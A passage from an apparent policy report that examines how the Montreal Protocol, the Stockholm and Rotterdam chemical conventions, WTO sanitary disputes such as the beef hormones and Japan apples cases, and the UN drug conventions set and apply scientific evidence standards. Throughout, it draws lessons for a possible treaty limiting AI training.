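By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mostly to make insulating foam, and reported production was close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as it had before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

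Leaks from old foam or a shift in atmospheric circulation could have slowed the decline in CFC-11, so the slowdown alone did not prove that anyone was breaking the rules. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

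The monitoring exposed the problem, but only after about six years, and scientists could not locate the rest of the increase because too few stations were close enough to other possible sources, a gap that remains. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also considered HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions are higher than countries report. They asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged states to share their data voluntarily.

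Any government can sample the atmosphere to check what the others declare. A cap on AI training would have no equivalent check, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the air that a foreign laboratory could measure.

The most recent full assessment, from 2022, projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the main report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

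One year's ozone hole is poor evidence for or against those projections. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, but scientists attribute its size mainly to unusually strong and persistent polar winds, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Ozone concentrations inside it were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

### Science or substitutes

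People often cite the Montreal Protocol as a case of governments following the science. Sceptics argue that governments did so because the chemical industry had substitutes to sell. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had researched alternatives in the 1970s and said in 1986 that it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers also expected restrictions at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors. The cost was low too. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated it at about $21 billion for the United States, against benefits worth trillions, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths.

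The timing of DuPont's decisions counts against the strong version of this view. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its results on 15 March, and on 24 March the company said it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial position can't have changed much in those three weeks. The government's estimate of huge benefits also depended on the science, since nobody could have estimated the number of cancers without a model linking CFCs to ozone and ozone to ultraviolet light.

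But the sceptics are largely right about the pace of the cuts. Developed countries were due to phase out methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide, by 2005. American farmers said they lacked workable alternatives for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and the parties let the United States use more than a third as much that year as it had in 1991.

The Montreal Protocol exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that factories consume in making other chemicals, from its limits. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. They now estimate that about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Use of these feedstocks also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, although the parties had expected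 it to decline. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected from some feedstock uses. When the parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025, their negotiating group could not reach agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The parties have been slow to act on feedstocks even though they acted quickly on CFCs under the same treaty, with the same panels and voting rules.

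The difference seems to depend more on what a cut would cost and whom it would affect than on the quality of the science. DuPont could stop selling one refrigerant and sell another. An AI developer that had to stop its largest training runs might have no comparable product to switch to, and would probably fight the assessment harder.

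## The Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions: chemicals listed by written criteria

The Montreal Protocol only requires its parties to consider expert assessments, while the Stockholm Convention of 2001 specifies what the experts must find before a chemical is listed. The convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that break down slowly, build up in animals and people, and travel far from where they were used. The original list had twelve, including the insecticide DDT and the PCBs in old electrical equipment. To add another, a government has to get it through three stages of expert review and then the conference of the parties.

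By October 2025 the conference had listed all 22 chemicals that its experts had recommended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, also has written criteria and an expert committee. But its members agreed in 2006 that white asbestos met the criteria and have failed to list it since.

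### Screening by numbers

Any party to the Stockholm Convention can propose a chemical for listing. Once the secretariat has checked that the proposal is complete, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee screens the chemical to see whether it has all four properties required by the convention's *Annex D Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*.

| Property | Numerical criterion | Evidence that needs no number |
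|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that the chemical is persistent enough to consider |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if the chemical travels mainly by air and the case rests on its properties or on models | Measurements far from the source, or monitoring data that suggest transport by air, water or migratory species |
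| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that indicate possible harm |

A half-life is the time in which half of a substance disappears. After a year, about 1.6% is left if the half-life is two months, and a quarter if it is six months. The concentration factor compares the level in an animal with the level in the water around it. At a factor of 5,000, a fish in water with one microgram of the chemical per litre would carry about five milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Log Kow is a laboratory substitute for that measurement. A value of 5 means that the chemical is 100,000 times more concentrated in octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves roughly like body fat, than in the water next to it. In the two days set by the air criterion, a wind of 20 kilometres an hour would carry a chemical almost 1,000 kilometres.

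A chemical can usually pass without meeting the numerical thresholds. For example, the committee may decide that a chemical with a half-life of five months in soil is still "otherwise sufficiently persistent". The convention requires the committee to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way". The thresholds therefore mainly save time on the easy cases, and the committee has to judge the others.

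States made the criteria harder to change than the list. Three quarters of the parties voting can add a chemical, but changing the criteria in Annex D requires consensus, and the change then binds every party.

### "Likely" harm

A chemical that meets the screening criteria gets a risk profile under Annex E. This longer study covers how much factories produce, what the chemical does to living things, where scientists have measured it, and how much of it reaches people and wildlife in remote places.

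Under Article 8(7), the committee must then decide whether the chemical is "likely", as a result of its long-range transport, to cause significant harm to health or the environment, such that "global action is warranted". Under the same article, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding" (treaty text on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental agreements).

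This is an evidence standard, but it leaves room for judgment. "Likely" resembles the "more likely than not" of the landlord and tenant example, but the convention doesn't define it, and two careful toxicologists could interpret it as different probabilities. Whether a harm warrants action by every country is also partly a political question, and the convention has experts answer it first.

The committee considers costs only after this finding. Under Annex F, it examines possible control measures, including whether alternatives exist, what they cost, and how a ban would affect farming and public health. This order should prevent anyone from arguing that a pesticide is harmless because farmers can't do without it.

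The committee then recommends whether to list the chemical for elimination (Annex A), for restriction (Annex B), or as an unintended by-product that states should reduce (Annex C). The conference decides "in a precautionary manner". It tries for consensus, and if that fails, it can adopt the listing by a three-quarters vote. If all 186 parties voted, 47 could block a listing.

The appeals favour whoever wants a chemical listed. If the committee sets a proposal aside, the proposing state can ask it to reconsider, and if the committee rejects the proposal a second time, the conference can overrule it. States that oppose a listing have no equivalent appeal when the committee lets a proposal through and have to wait for the conference.

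### Experts nominated by governments

The committee has 31 members, all specialists in assessing or managing chemicals. Governments nominate them, and the conference appoints them, taking regional balance into account. Like the conference, they try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two thirds of those present and voting can adopt a recommendation.

They needed that power for endosulfan, an insecticide that the European Community and its member states proposed for listing. India, the world's largest producer and user, maintained that the evidence of harm was insufficient. Opponents also argued that endosulfan did not meet the screening criteria. They cited measurements in which half of its main form broke down within 22 days in neutral water and about seven hours in alkaline water, far below the two-month criterion, and noted that seawater is alkaline.

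Those figures were not enough to decide whether the chemical met the persistence criterion. The seven-hour result was for water at pH 9, and the sea is closer to pH 8. A chemical can also meet the criterion in soil or sediment, however quickly it disappears from water. Annex D also covers the substances that a chemical turns into, not only the original compound.

The committee first voted in October 2008. According to Down To Earth's *But noose tightens* (2008), 24 of the 28 members present voted that endosulfan met the screening criteria. The Indian and Chinese members refused to vote, and the member from Sierra Leone and the German chair abstained. The committee voted on the risk profile in 2009 and on the control options in October 2010, when it recommended a ban with exemptions. Bloomberg Law's *U.N. POPs Review Panel Votes to Recommend Ban on Endosulfan* (2010) reported that India objected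 again.

At the conference in Geneva in April 2011, India tried to circulate a statement on behalf of the Asia-Pacific countries suggesting that endosulfan posed no health hazard. Bahrain, Qatar and Jordan opposed it. China, another major producer, supported a conditional ban. India then insisted on consensus because it feared being isolated in a vote, according to Down To Earth's *Endosulfan banned, conditionally*. A draft regional statement published by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research organisation, wrongly claimed that voting on such matters was "clearly inconsistent with the Convention's text". The text provides for votes in both the committee and the conference.

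The conference listed endosulfan on 29 April 2011, two and a half years after the first vote. The two members who refused to vote in 2008 came from major producing countries, which suggests that national interests can still influence a committee of experts. The listing also suggests that those interests do limited damage when one or two members can't stop a recommendation.

### The criterion without a number

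Proposals tend to be delayed at the risk profile stage, as happened with chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can harm children's developing brains. The European Union proposed listing it in 2021, and the proposal passed the screening in January 2022. That September the committee put off the risk profile because some members questioned how severe the adverse effects were. It adopted the profile in October 2023 and recommended listing in September 2024. The conference agreed in May 2025.

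Adverse effects are the only property in Annex D without a numerical criterion. At the second stage, the committee must also find that a chemical's long-range transport is likely to lead to significant harm, so evidence that a pesticide harms the people who spray it is not enough.

In October 2025 that link delayed progress on the brominated and mixed brominated-chlorinated dioxins and furans, a group of chemicals that form when people burn waste or recycle certain plastics. Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and scientists have tested only some of them. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who drafted the risk profile, estimated the toxicity of untested variants from that of similar chemicals, a method called read-across. He said some of the chemicals were among the most toxic the committee had recently reviewed.

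Most members who spoke wanted to proceed, partly because the chlorinated versions had been on the list from the start. The members from India, China and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing. The Indian member, Amit Raj, cited studies saying that little was known about the substances. The chair, Peter Dawson, would not allow discussion of the studies because they were not in the draft profile and the other members had had no chance to review them. The committee put off its decision and asked for more information on the link between transport and effects on human health.

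Dawson and an environmental group had both reminded the members that a lack of full certainty should not stop a proposal, but this made little difference. That clause doesn't answer a member who objects that harm has not been shown to be likely, because such a member isn't demanding full certainty. The committee could have tried a two-thirds vote, as it did over endosulfan, but it usually prefers to wait a year and collect more data. It reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, for ten years before recommending them for listing.

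### Exemptions and refusals

A state that unsuccessfully opposes a listing can still avoid being bound by it. For most parties, a listing takes effect one year after the United Nations notifies them of it, unless they refuse it in writing before then. A party may also declare when it joins that each new listing will bind it only once it ratifies that listing.

States use both routes. Three listings from 2023 entered into force for most parties on 26 February 2025, but Ethiopia had refused at least one of them, according to the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025). South Korea, which had made the declaration, accepted the amendments in April 2026, and they took effect there that July, 17 months later than for most parties, according to the United Nations' *République de Corée : acceptation d’amendements à l’annexe A* (2026).

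Under the Stockholm Convention, a state can register for an exemption for a specific use that the conference has allowed. The exemption normally expires five years after the chemical's listing enters into force. To keep it longer, the state has to justify its continuing need for the exemption, and the conference can extend it by up to five years at a time.

Getting an exemption in the first place is easier. The committee recommended seven for chlorpyrifos, and the number rose to 22 during the 2025 negotiations (Down To Earth, *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*, 2025). They include uses against particular pests on particular crops, ticks on cattle, and termites in building foundations. India's pesticide manufacturers had campaigned against the listing with their government's support, and their trade press presented the exemptions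 as a success.

When the committee next met, several people complained that the conference had undone its work. The International Pollutants Elimination Network, a campaign group, said states had added exemptions "just in case". Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, thought some countries had examined their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee had recommended listing. But Joswa Aoudou, the member from Cameroon, welcomed the conference's flexibility and said that a year earlier the committee had ignored good evidence for some of the exemptions.

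Both complaints point to the same gap in the convention, which sets an evidence standard for listing a chemical but no comparable standard for exempting a use of it. Scientists spend years assessing whether a chemical should be listed, while diplomats may decide on exemptions in a few days.

The process is also slow. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) notified the parties of the chlorpyrifos listing on 16 December 2025, seven months after the conference, so the listing takes effect on 16 December 2026. The exemptions then run until the end of 2031, about ten years after the chemical was proposed for listing, unless the conference extends them.

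### Asbestos and the single objection

Listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention requires exporters to get the importing country's consent before they ship it, but does not ban it. The evidence standard for listing is modest. Governments notify the secretariat when they have banned or severely restricted a chemical at home, and the treaty's Chemical Review Committee checks these notifications against written criteria. The committee can recommend listing the chemical once two notifications from different regions meet the criteria.

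The conference must then agree to the listing by consensus and cannot put it to a vote. In 2006 it accepted that chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the criteria. Chrysotile causes cancer, and all the other forms of asbestos were already on the list. But chrysotile was the form that companies still traded in large quantities, for products such as pipes and roofing, and several governments refused to list it.

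| Conference | Reported objectors |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

The names for 2011 come from Insurance Journal (2011), and those for 2023 come from *UN Convention Defiled* (Kazan-Allen, 2023), which argues strongly for a listing. Only Kyrgyzstan appears all three times. Canada, then a leading exporter, was prominent among the early objectors. *Carcinogenic White Asbestos Not Added to Toxic Export List* (Sreeraman, 2008) reported a Canadian member of parliament's claim that his government had pressed customers such as India and Vietnam to object too. Canada later dropped off the list of objectors, but the result did not change.

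In May 2025 six parties opposed listing chrysotile, and the conference put it on the agenda for its next meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Panama is due to host that meeting in April 2027, more than twenty years after the conference accepted the evidence.

Chrysotile is no longer unusual in being recommended for listing but blocked. The 2025 conference listed two pesticides but could not agree on eight other recommended chemicals, according to a European Union account published by the Austrian Parliament. Some opponents now also dispute the evidence. Russia denied that chlorpyrifos met the criteria, and Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala and Iran said the same of the fungicide iprodione. Countries do not have to prove such claims, because an objection blocks a listing whether or not it disputes the evidence.

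Several developing countries objected on economic grounds. They said that private certification schemes for farm products treat a Rotterdam listing as a reason to prohibit a pesticide, so a listing would turn a rule about information into something closer to a ban. Observers replied that the main certifiers already classed these chemicals as hazardous.

### Attempts to change the rule

In 2017 some governments proposed allowing a chemical to be listed by a 75% vote. The states that opposed listing asbestos also blocked this proposal, according to Hazards, a magazine that campaigns on workplace safety.

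A 2023 proposal to amend the Rotterdam Convention would have created a new annex for chemicals that met the criteria but had failed to get consensus. The consent procedure for these chemicals would have applied only among countries that ratified the change. Because the proposal would have amended the convention itself, it needed three quarters of the votes, which it narrowly missed. Oddly, a three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment to the convention's main text, while one state can stop the addition of a single chemical to its list.

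In 2025 Kazakhstan made a proposal in the other direction, which would have let the conference drop any item it had failed to settle after three ordinary meetings. This would have suited the opponents of listing asbestos. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. The parties also discussed a permanent committee on the convention's effectiveness but agreed on little more than training the experts and gathering more information. They deferred the disputed voting provisions in the rules of procedure to the Panama meeting.

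### One insecticide, two results

The parties to both conventions considered chlorpyrifos in Geneva during the same two weeks of 2025. The Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it, but the Rotterdam parties, mostly the same governments, could not agree on the much weaker measure of requiring exporters to ask permission before shipping it.

The voting rule probably explains much of the difference. A government that opposed the Stockholm listing knew it might lose a vote, so it had a reason to bargain for exemptions, while a government that opposed the Rotterdam listing could block it by objecting. The scientific evidence on chlorpyrifos was the same on both days, so it can't explain the difference.

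But the Stockholm Convention also made agreement easier by offering 22 exemptions and a year to opt out. Without those provisions, a three-quarters vote might have driven some large producers out of the treaty. Consensus can also work when no determined government has much to lose. The Rotterdam list has more than fifty chemicals on it, and one of the two additions in 2025 was a formulation of the pesticide fenthion, ten years after the conference had agreed that it met the criteria.

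The most important design choice is whether a state that rejects the experts' finding can refuse it only for itself or for everyone. When Ethiopia refused a Stockholm listing, the rule stayed in place for other countries. But when six governments refused to list chrysotile, every importer was left without the protection, including those that wanted it. Even a carefully written evidence standard has little effect if one state can refuse the result for all, as Scher and colleagues' draft would allow by giving vetoes to the United States and China.

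## The World Trade Organization: judging whether a rule rests on a risk assessment

Expert committees apply the evidence standards in the chemicals treaties, and no court regularly checks their reasoning. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers global trade rules, write their own food and farming rules, but another member can challenge a rule for lacking scientific support. The judges in these cases have had to decide what it means for a rule to be based on science, and have done so in more detail than anyone in the regimes described so far.

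The cases arise under the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement. It has been in force since 1995 and covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, diseases and pests. Governments wanted to stop one another from using such rules to keep out foreign farm products, while keeping the right to protect health. A panel, normally of three people, hears a dispute first and can consult scientists. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, where three members hear each case.

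### What the agreement requires

Most of the disputes turn on four provisions:

- Article 2.2 requires a measure to be based on scientific principles. A state may not maintain it without "sufficient scientific evidence", unless Article 5.7 applies.
- Article 5.1 requires a measure to be based on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances".
- Article 3.3 lets a state aim for more protection than an international standard provides, such as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards. The state still needs a risk assessment.
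- Article 5.7 lets a state adopt a provisional measure when the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.

Annex A defines risk assessment in two ways. For pests and diseases, a government must evaluate the likelihood that they will enter, establish themselves or spread, and the possible biological and economic consequences. It must do this "according to" the measures it might apply. For additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, it must evaluate only the "potential" for adverse effects on health.

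A government that fears imported timber carries a beetle has to estimate how likely the beetle is to arrive and spread under several possible rules, such as heat treatment, inspection or a ban. If it fears a toxin in imported nuts, it has to examine whether the toxin, at the levels found in nuts, could make people ill. The second task is easier because it concerns the "potential" for harm, which means a possibility, while the first concerns "likelihood", which the Appellate Body has interpreted as probability.

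### Hormones in beef

In 1981 the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, began restricting the use of hormones in livestock. By 1988 it had banned both the use of hormones to make cattle grow faster and imports of meat from treated animals. Farmers in the United States and Canada used six such hormones, three natural and three synthetic. Both governments complained to the WTO in 1996, and the panel found against the EC.

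The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) upheld that result but rejected much of the panel's reasoning. The panel had seemed to require a risk assessment to show a minimum size of risk, but the Appellate Body found no such requirement in the agreement. A government can rely on an assessment carried out by another country or an international organisation, and it does not have to prove that its officials had read one when they wrote the rule. The assessment must "sufficiently warrant", or reasonably support, the measure.

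A risk assessment doesn't have to reflect majority scientific opinion. The Appellate Body observed that governments usually follow mainstream science, but that a responsible government may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". This is easier to justify when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent. Disagreement among qualified scientists can be a sign that the science is uncertain.

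The panel had also tried to separate risk assessment, which it considered scientific, from risk management, which it considered political. The Appellate Body refused to narrow risk assessment on this basis, because the agreement does not mention risk management. Assessors may therefore consider whether farmers will give cattle too much of a drug and whether inspectors will detect it. The relevant risk is the risk "in the real world where people live and work and die", and a laboratory test of correctly treated meat could underestimate it.

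These rulings gave the EC a good deal of freedom, but it still lost, because its evidence was about the wrong risk. It had submitted three main kinds of material:

- Reports by an EC scientific group and a United Nations expert committee had studied residues of the hormones in meat. They concluded that five of the six were safe if farmers followed good practice.
- Monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and articles by individual scientists, showed that these kinds of hormone can cause cancer. They did not examine the small amounts left in meat.
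- A paper from a 1995 conference set out a method for studying misuse of the drugs, but did not investigate how much misuse there was in the United States, Canada or other exporting countries.

One of the panel's own experts, Dr Lucier, came closest to supporting the ban. He said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat treated with oestrogen. The Appellate Body calculated in a footnote that this could mean up to 371 cancers in the EU, which then had 371 million people, though about half that number would be closer because Lucier had spoken only of women. It gave the estimate little weight because of the evidence, not because the number was small. Lucier had not relied on studies of hormone residues in meat, and the studies that did examine residues had reached the opposite conclusion.

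For the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, there was almost no evidence. The United States and Canada had assessed it but declined to submit their material, which they called proprietary and confidential. The EC had no assessment of its own, so it lost on this hormone too, even though its opponents could have helped to fill the gap in the evidence. Under an AI treaty with a similar rule, a country that wanted to restrict a product would have the same problem if developers could withhold their safety tests.

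The panel had ruled that a government must justify its own measure, particularly if the measure departs from an international standard. The Appellate Body reversed this and required the complaining country to start by making a case that would succeed if the other side did not answer it. The reversal made less difference than might be expected, because the Appellate Body found that the United States and Canada had already made such a case.

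The EC's motives made no difference to the result either. The panel suspected protectionism, partly because the EC did not limit the natural hormones in eggs and broccoli, which can contain more of them than treated beef does. The Appellate Body thought this comparison was absurd. It accepted that Europeans were worried about cancer and about a black market in veterinary drugs, and noted that the EC had banned its own farmers from using the hormones. A government can thus act in good faith, treat foreign and domestic producers alike, and still break the agreement because it has not assessed the risk.

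### Apples, and when evidence is insufficient

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Growers first reported it in New York State in 1793, and it reached New Zealand in 1919 and Britain in 1957. Japan, which said it was free of the disease, accepted American apples only from approved orchards in Washington and Oregon. Each orchard had to be free of fire blight and have a 500-metre buffer zone. Officials had to inspect the orchard at least three times a year, and exporters had to disinfect the apples, the harvest containers and the packing plant with chlorine.

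The United States argued that it exported only mature apples without symptoms, and that these did not spread fire blight. The panel's experts largely agreed. They considered such apples unlikely to be infected. Even if a diseased one reached Japan, the bacteria would have to travel from the fruit to a living plant, and no experiment had shown this happening. The panel called the risk negligible and Japan's combined requirements "clearly disproportionate" to it. It found no rational relationship between the measure and the evidence, and therefore concluded that Japan had breached Article 2.2.

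Japan appealed, arguing that nobody knew how fire blight had crossed the oceans and that the panel should have respected its cautious reading of the evidence. It also feared that exporters might ship diseased apples by mistake. The WTO Appellate Body's *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003) rejected these arguments. A panel has to assess the facts objectively, which it can't do if it must prefer the importing country's view to the experts'. A party that asserts a fact also has to prove it. The United States therefore had to make a case about the apples it normally exported, while Japan had to substantiate its fear that diseased apples would be shipped by mistake. Nothing in the record suggested that any had ever arrived.

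Japan's fallback was that its rules were a provisional measure under Article 5.7. A government that uses this route must meet four conditions, which the Appellate Body had first set out in *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999):

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available, including information from international organisations and from other countries' measures.
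3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government that fails to meet any one of these conditions loses. The fourth condition requires it to review the measure within a reasonable period, but the agreement doesn't specify a number of years. In the 1999 case, which concerned Japan's requirement to test pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit, the Appellate Body held that a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get. Japan could have collected the information fairly easily, so the Appellate Body found that roughly four years from when the agreement took effect was too long to go without a review.

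In the apples case, Japan failed the first condition, so the others didn't matter. It argued that evidence could be insufficient either because a risk was new and nobody had studied it, or because long study had failed to resolve it, as Japan believed was true of fire blight. The Appellate Body replied that scientific uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it doesn't allow an adequate risk assessment, whether in numbers or in words. Two centuries of experience and a large body of good research were enough for an adequate assessment of the risk from apples.

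A hypothetical food dye shows the difference between scientific uncertainty and insufficient evidence. Suppose careful studies put the lifetime cancer risk from eating the dye between zero and three in a million. The risk is uncertain, but a government can still write an adequate assessment and base a permanent rule on it. Now suppose there are forty studies, but their methods are so poor that nobody can tell whether the dye even enters the bloodstream. The evidence is then insufficient despite the amount of research. The Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 could cover a case like the second one.

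A government can therefore lose the right to a provisional measure because the science has improved, even if important questions are still open. It then has to defend the measure under the ordinary rules. For Japan this meant Articles 2.2 and 5.1, and it lost on both. Its risk assessment had not evaluated apples separately from other plants that carry fire blight, and had not considered alternatives to its existing measures.

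### The second hormones case

The EC kept its ban after losing in 1998, and the following year the WTO authorised the United States and Canada to retaliate with extra duties on European goods. Meanwhile, the EC commissioned seventeen studies and asked its scientific committee to review the evidence again. In 2003 it adopted a new directive that made the ban on the natural hormone oestradiol-17β permanent, because the committee had concluded that this hormone could both start and promote cancer. The ban on the other five hormones became provisional. The EC then argued that it had complied with the 1998 ruling, so the duties should end.

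A new panel consulted scientists, weighed their opinions and decided that the EC's evidence supported neither part of the ban. The Appellate Body reversed these findings in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008) and in a parallel report on Canada's import duties. It thought the panel had in effect carried out its own risk assessment by choosing the scientists it found most convincing.

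A panel is supposed to review the government's assessment instead. It first identifies the science behind the measure and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source. That source may hold a minority view, but the work must be rigorous enough for scientists in the field to regard it as legitimate science, even if they disagree with it. The panel then examines whether the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, and whether the conclusions sufficiently warrant the measure. It may ask experts for help with each step, but it may not ask them which answer is correct.

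This test suits judges who are not scientists. A trade lawyer can't tell whether a trace of oestradiol causes cancer, but with some help can probably notice when a report's conclusion doesn't follow from its data. The test also gives two governments more room to read the same evidence differently. In 1998 the Appellate Body said only that a panel should neither redo a government's investigation nor defer to it completely. The apples panel relied heavily on its experts' view of the risk. Japan might have had a slightly better chance under the 2008 test, but it would still have needed credible science showing that healthy, ripe apples could carry the disease to its orchards.

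The Appellate Body also relaxed the test for provisional measures. The panel had held that where an international standard already rested on a risk assessment, the evidence could become insufficient again only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called the old conclusions fundamentally into question. The Appellate Body considered this too rigid, because new studies can make an old assessment unreliable without proving it wrong. It also held that the panel had treated the EC unfairly by consulting two experts who had helped to prepare the United Nations assessments that the EC was disputing.

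The Appellate Body did not, however, decide whether the new ban complied with the agreement, because the panel's findings were too flawed for it to complete the analysis. Its decision clarified the legal test but left the dispute unresolved ten years after the first ruling. Under a 2009 settlement with the United States, the EU let in more beef from untreated cattle and kept its ban on beef from treated cattle.

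### Does the agreement penalise precaution?

Critics argue that these decisions punish governments for acting early. The EC argued similarly in 1998 that precaution had become a general principle of international law. The Appellate Body declined to settle that question. It found precaution reflected in Article 5.7 and in the right to exceed international standards, and told panels to remember that responsible governments tend to be prudent about irreversible harm. But it held that precaution could not replace the risk assessment that Article 5.1 requires.

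The critics are right that some specific evidence is almost impossible to get. If Lucier's estimate was correct, treated meat caused one in every 110,000 breast cancers, and no survey of patients could distinguish that case from the others. Laboratory work might suggest a mechanism but would leave the doses open to dispute. A company that sells a product may also have the best data on it and little reason to publish anything alarming.

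Defenders reply that the agreement leaves each state free to choose how much risk it will accept. Norway argued in the first hormones case that one country may want almost no deaths from a substance while another accepts one death per million people a year, and that the WTO has no say in either choice. It only judges whether there is a risk and whether the measure is a justified response to it. On this view, the EC could have aimed for zero additional cancers, however few it was trying to prevent.

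This is a good answer to the charge that the WTO imposes its own tolerance for risk. It is less helpful to a government that doesn't yet know whether there is a risk, which is when precaution matters most. Such a government has to use Article 5.7, which the EC expressly chose not to use in 1998. The first hormones ruling is weaker evidence against the agreement than critics often suggest, because the EC was defending a permanent ban with studies that mostly found the hormones safe. Article 5.7 would have required it to keep looking for better evidence and to review the ban, which seems a fair condition for acting before the evidence is in.

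In one respect the WTO requires less than the Stockholm Convention, whose experts must find that a chemical is likely to cause significant harm. For a contaminant in food, a WTO member's risk assessment need only find that harm is possible. The difference makes some sense, since the member is defending a rule for its own market, while a Stockholm listing commits most of the world to eliminating a product.

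WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, which allowed the United States to block appointments as terms expired. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, the body was left without the three members it needed to decide appeals on 11 December 2019, and the Biden administration continued to block appointments. The Appellate Body still completed its reports on Australia's plain packaging for tobacco in June 2020. Stewart (2020), in *WTO Appellate Body Reports on Australia's Plain Packaging of Tobacco Products*, described them as the last until members agree on reform. Without a quorum, a government that loses before a panel can file an appeal that nobody can hear, which stops the panel's ruling from becoming binding. The EU, Canada, China and other members agreed in 2020 to send appeals among themselves to arbitration,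 but the United States did not join them.

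## Drug and chemical weapons treaties: adding substances to control lists

WTO judges review a government's science after it has made a rule, but the United Nations drug conventions require a scientific assessment before the decision and divide authority between two bodies. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses how dangerous a drug is, and the 53 governments on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on whether to control it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, scientists only advise. The convention's lists of chemicals stayed unchanged from 1997 to 2020, and its members began to revise them only after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England.

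### Who decides what about a drug

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers most other controlled drugs, such as LSD, amphetamines and many tranquillisers. Each treaty has four lists, called schedules, which carry different controls.

A government or WHO can start a review of a drug, according to the Transnational Institute, a research group, in its *Guidance on the WHO review of psychoactive substances for international control*. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence then carries out the review. Its members come from WHO panels of specialists in drug dependence, medicine and pharmaceutical science, and governments do not appoint them. The committee usually does a preliminary review first to decide whether the drug needs a full one. It can skip that step if a government has formally submitted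 a notification about the drug, or if illegal laboratories are making an especially dangerous drug with no recognised medical use.

In the full review, the committee considers how useful the drug is in medicine, how likely people are to abuse it or become dependent, and how much harm it does to public health and society, as WHO describes in one of the committee's reports. It then applies the criteria of one of the two treaties:

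- Under the 1961 Convention, the drug must be liable to similar abuse, and produce similar ill effects, to drugs already on the main lists, or be convertible into one of them. WHO guidelines tell the committee to start here, by asking whether the effects are like those of morphine, cocaine or cannabis.
- Under the 1971 Convention, the drug must be able to cause dependence and act on the central nervous system in certain ways, or else resemble a listed substance. There must also be "sufficient evidence" that people abuse it, or are likely to, on a scale that warrants international control.

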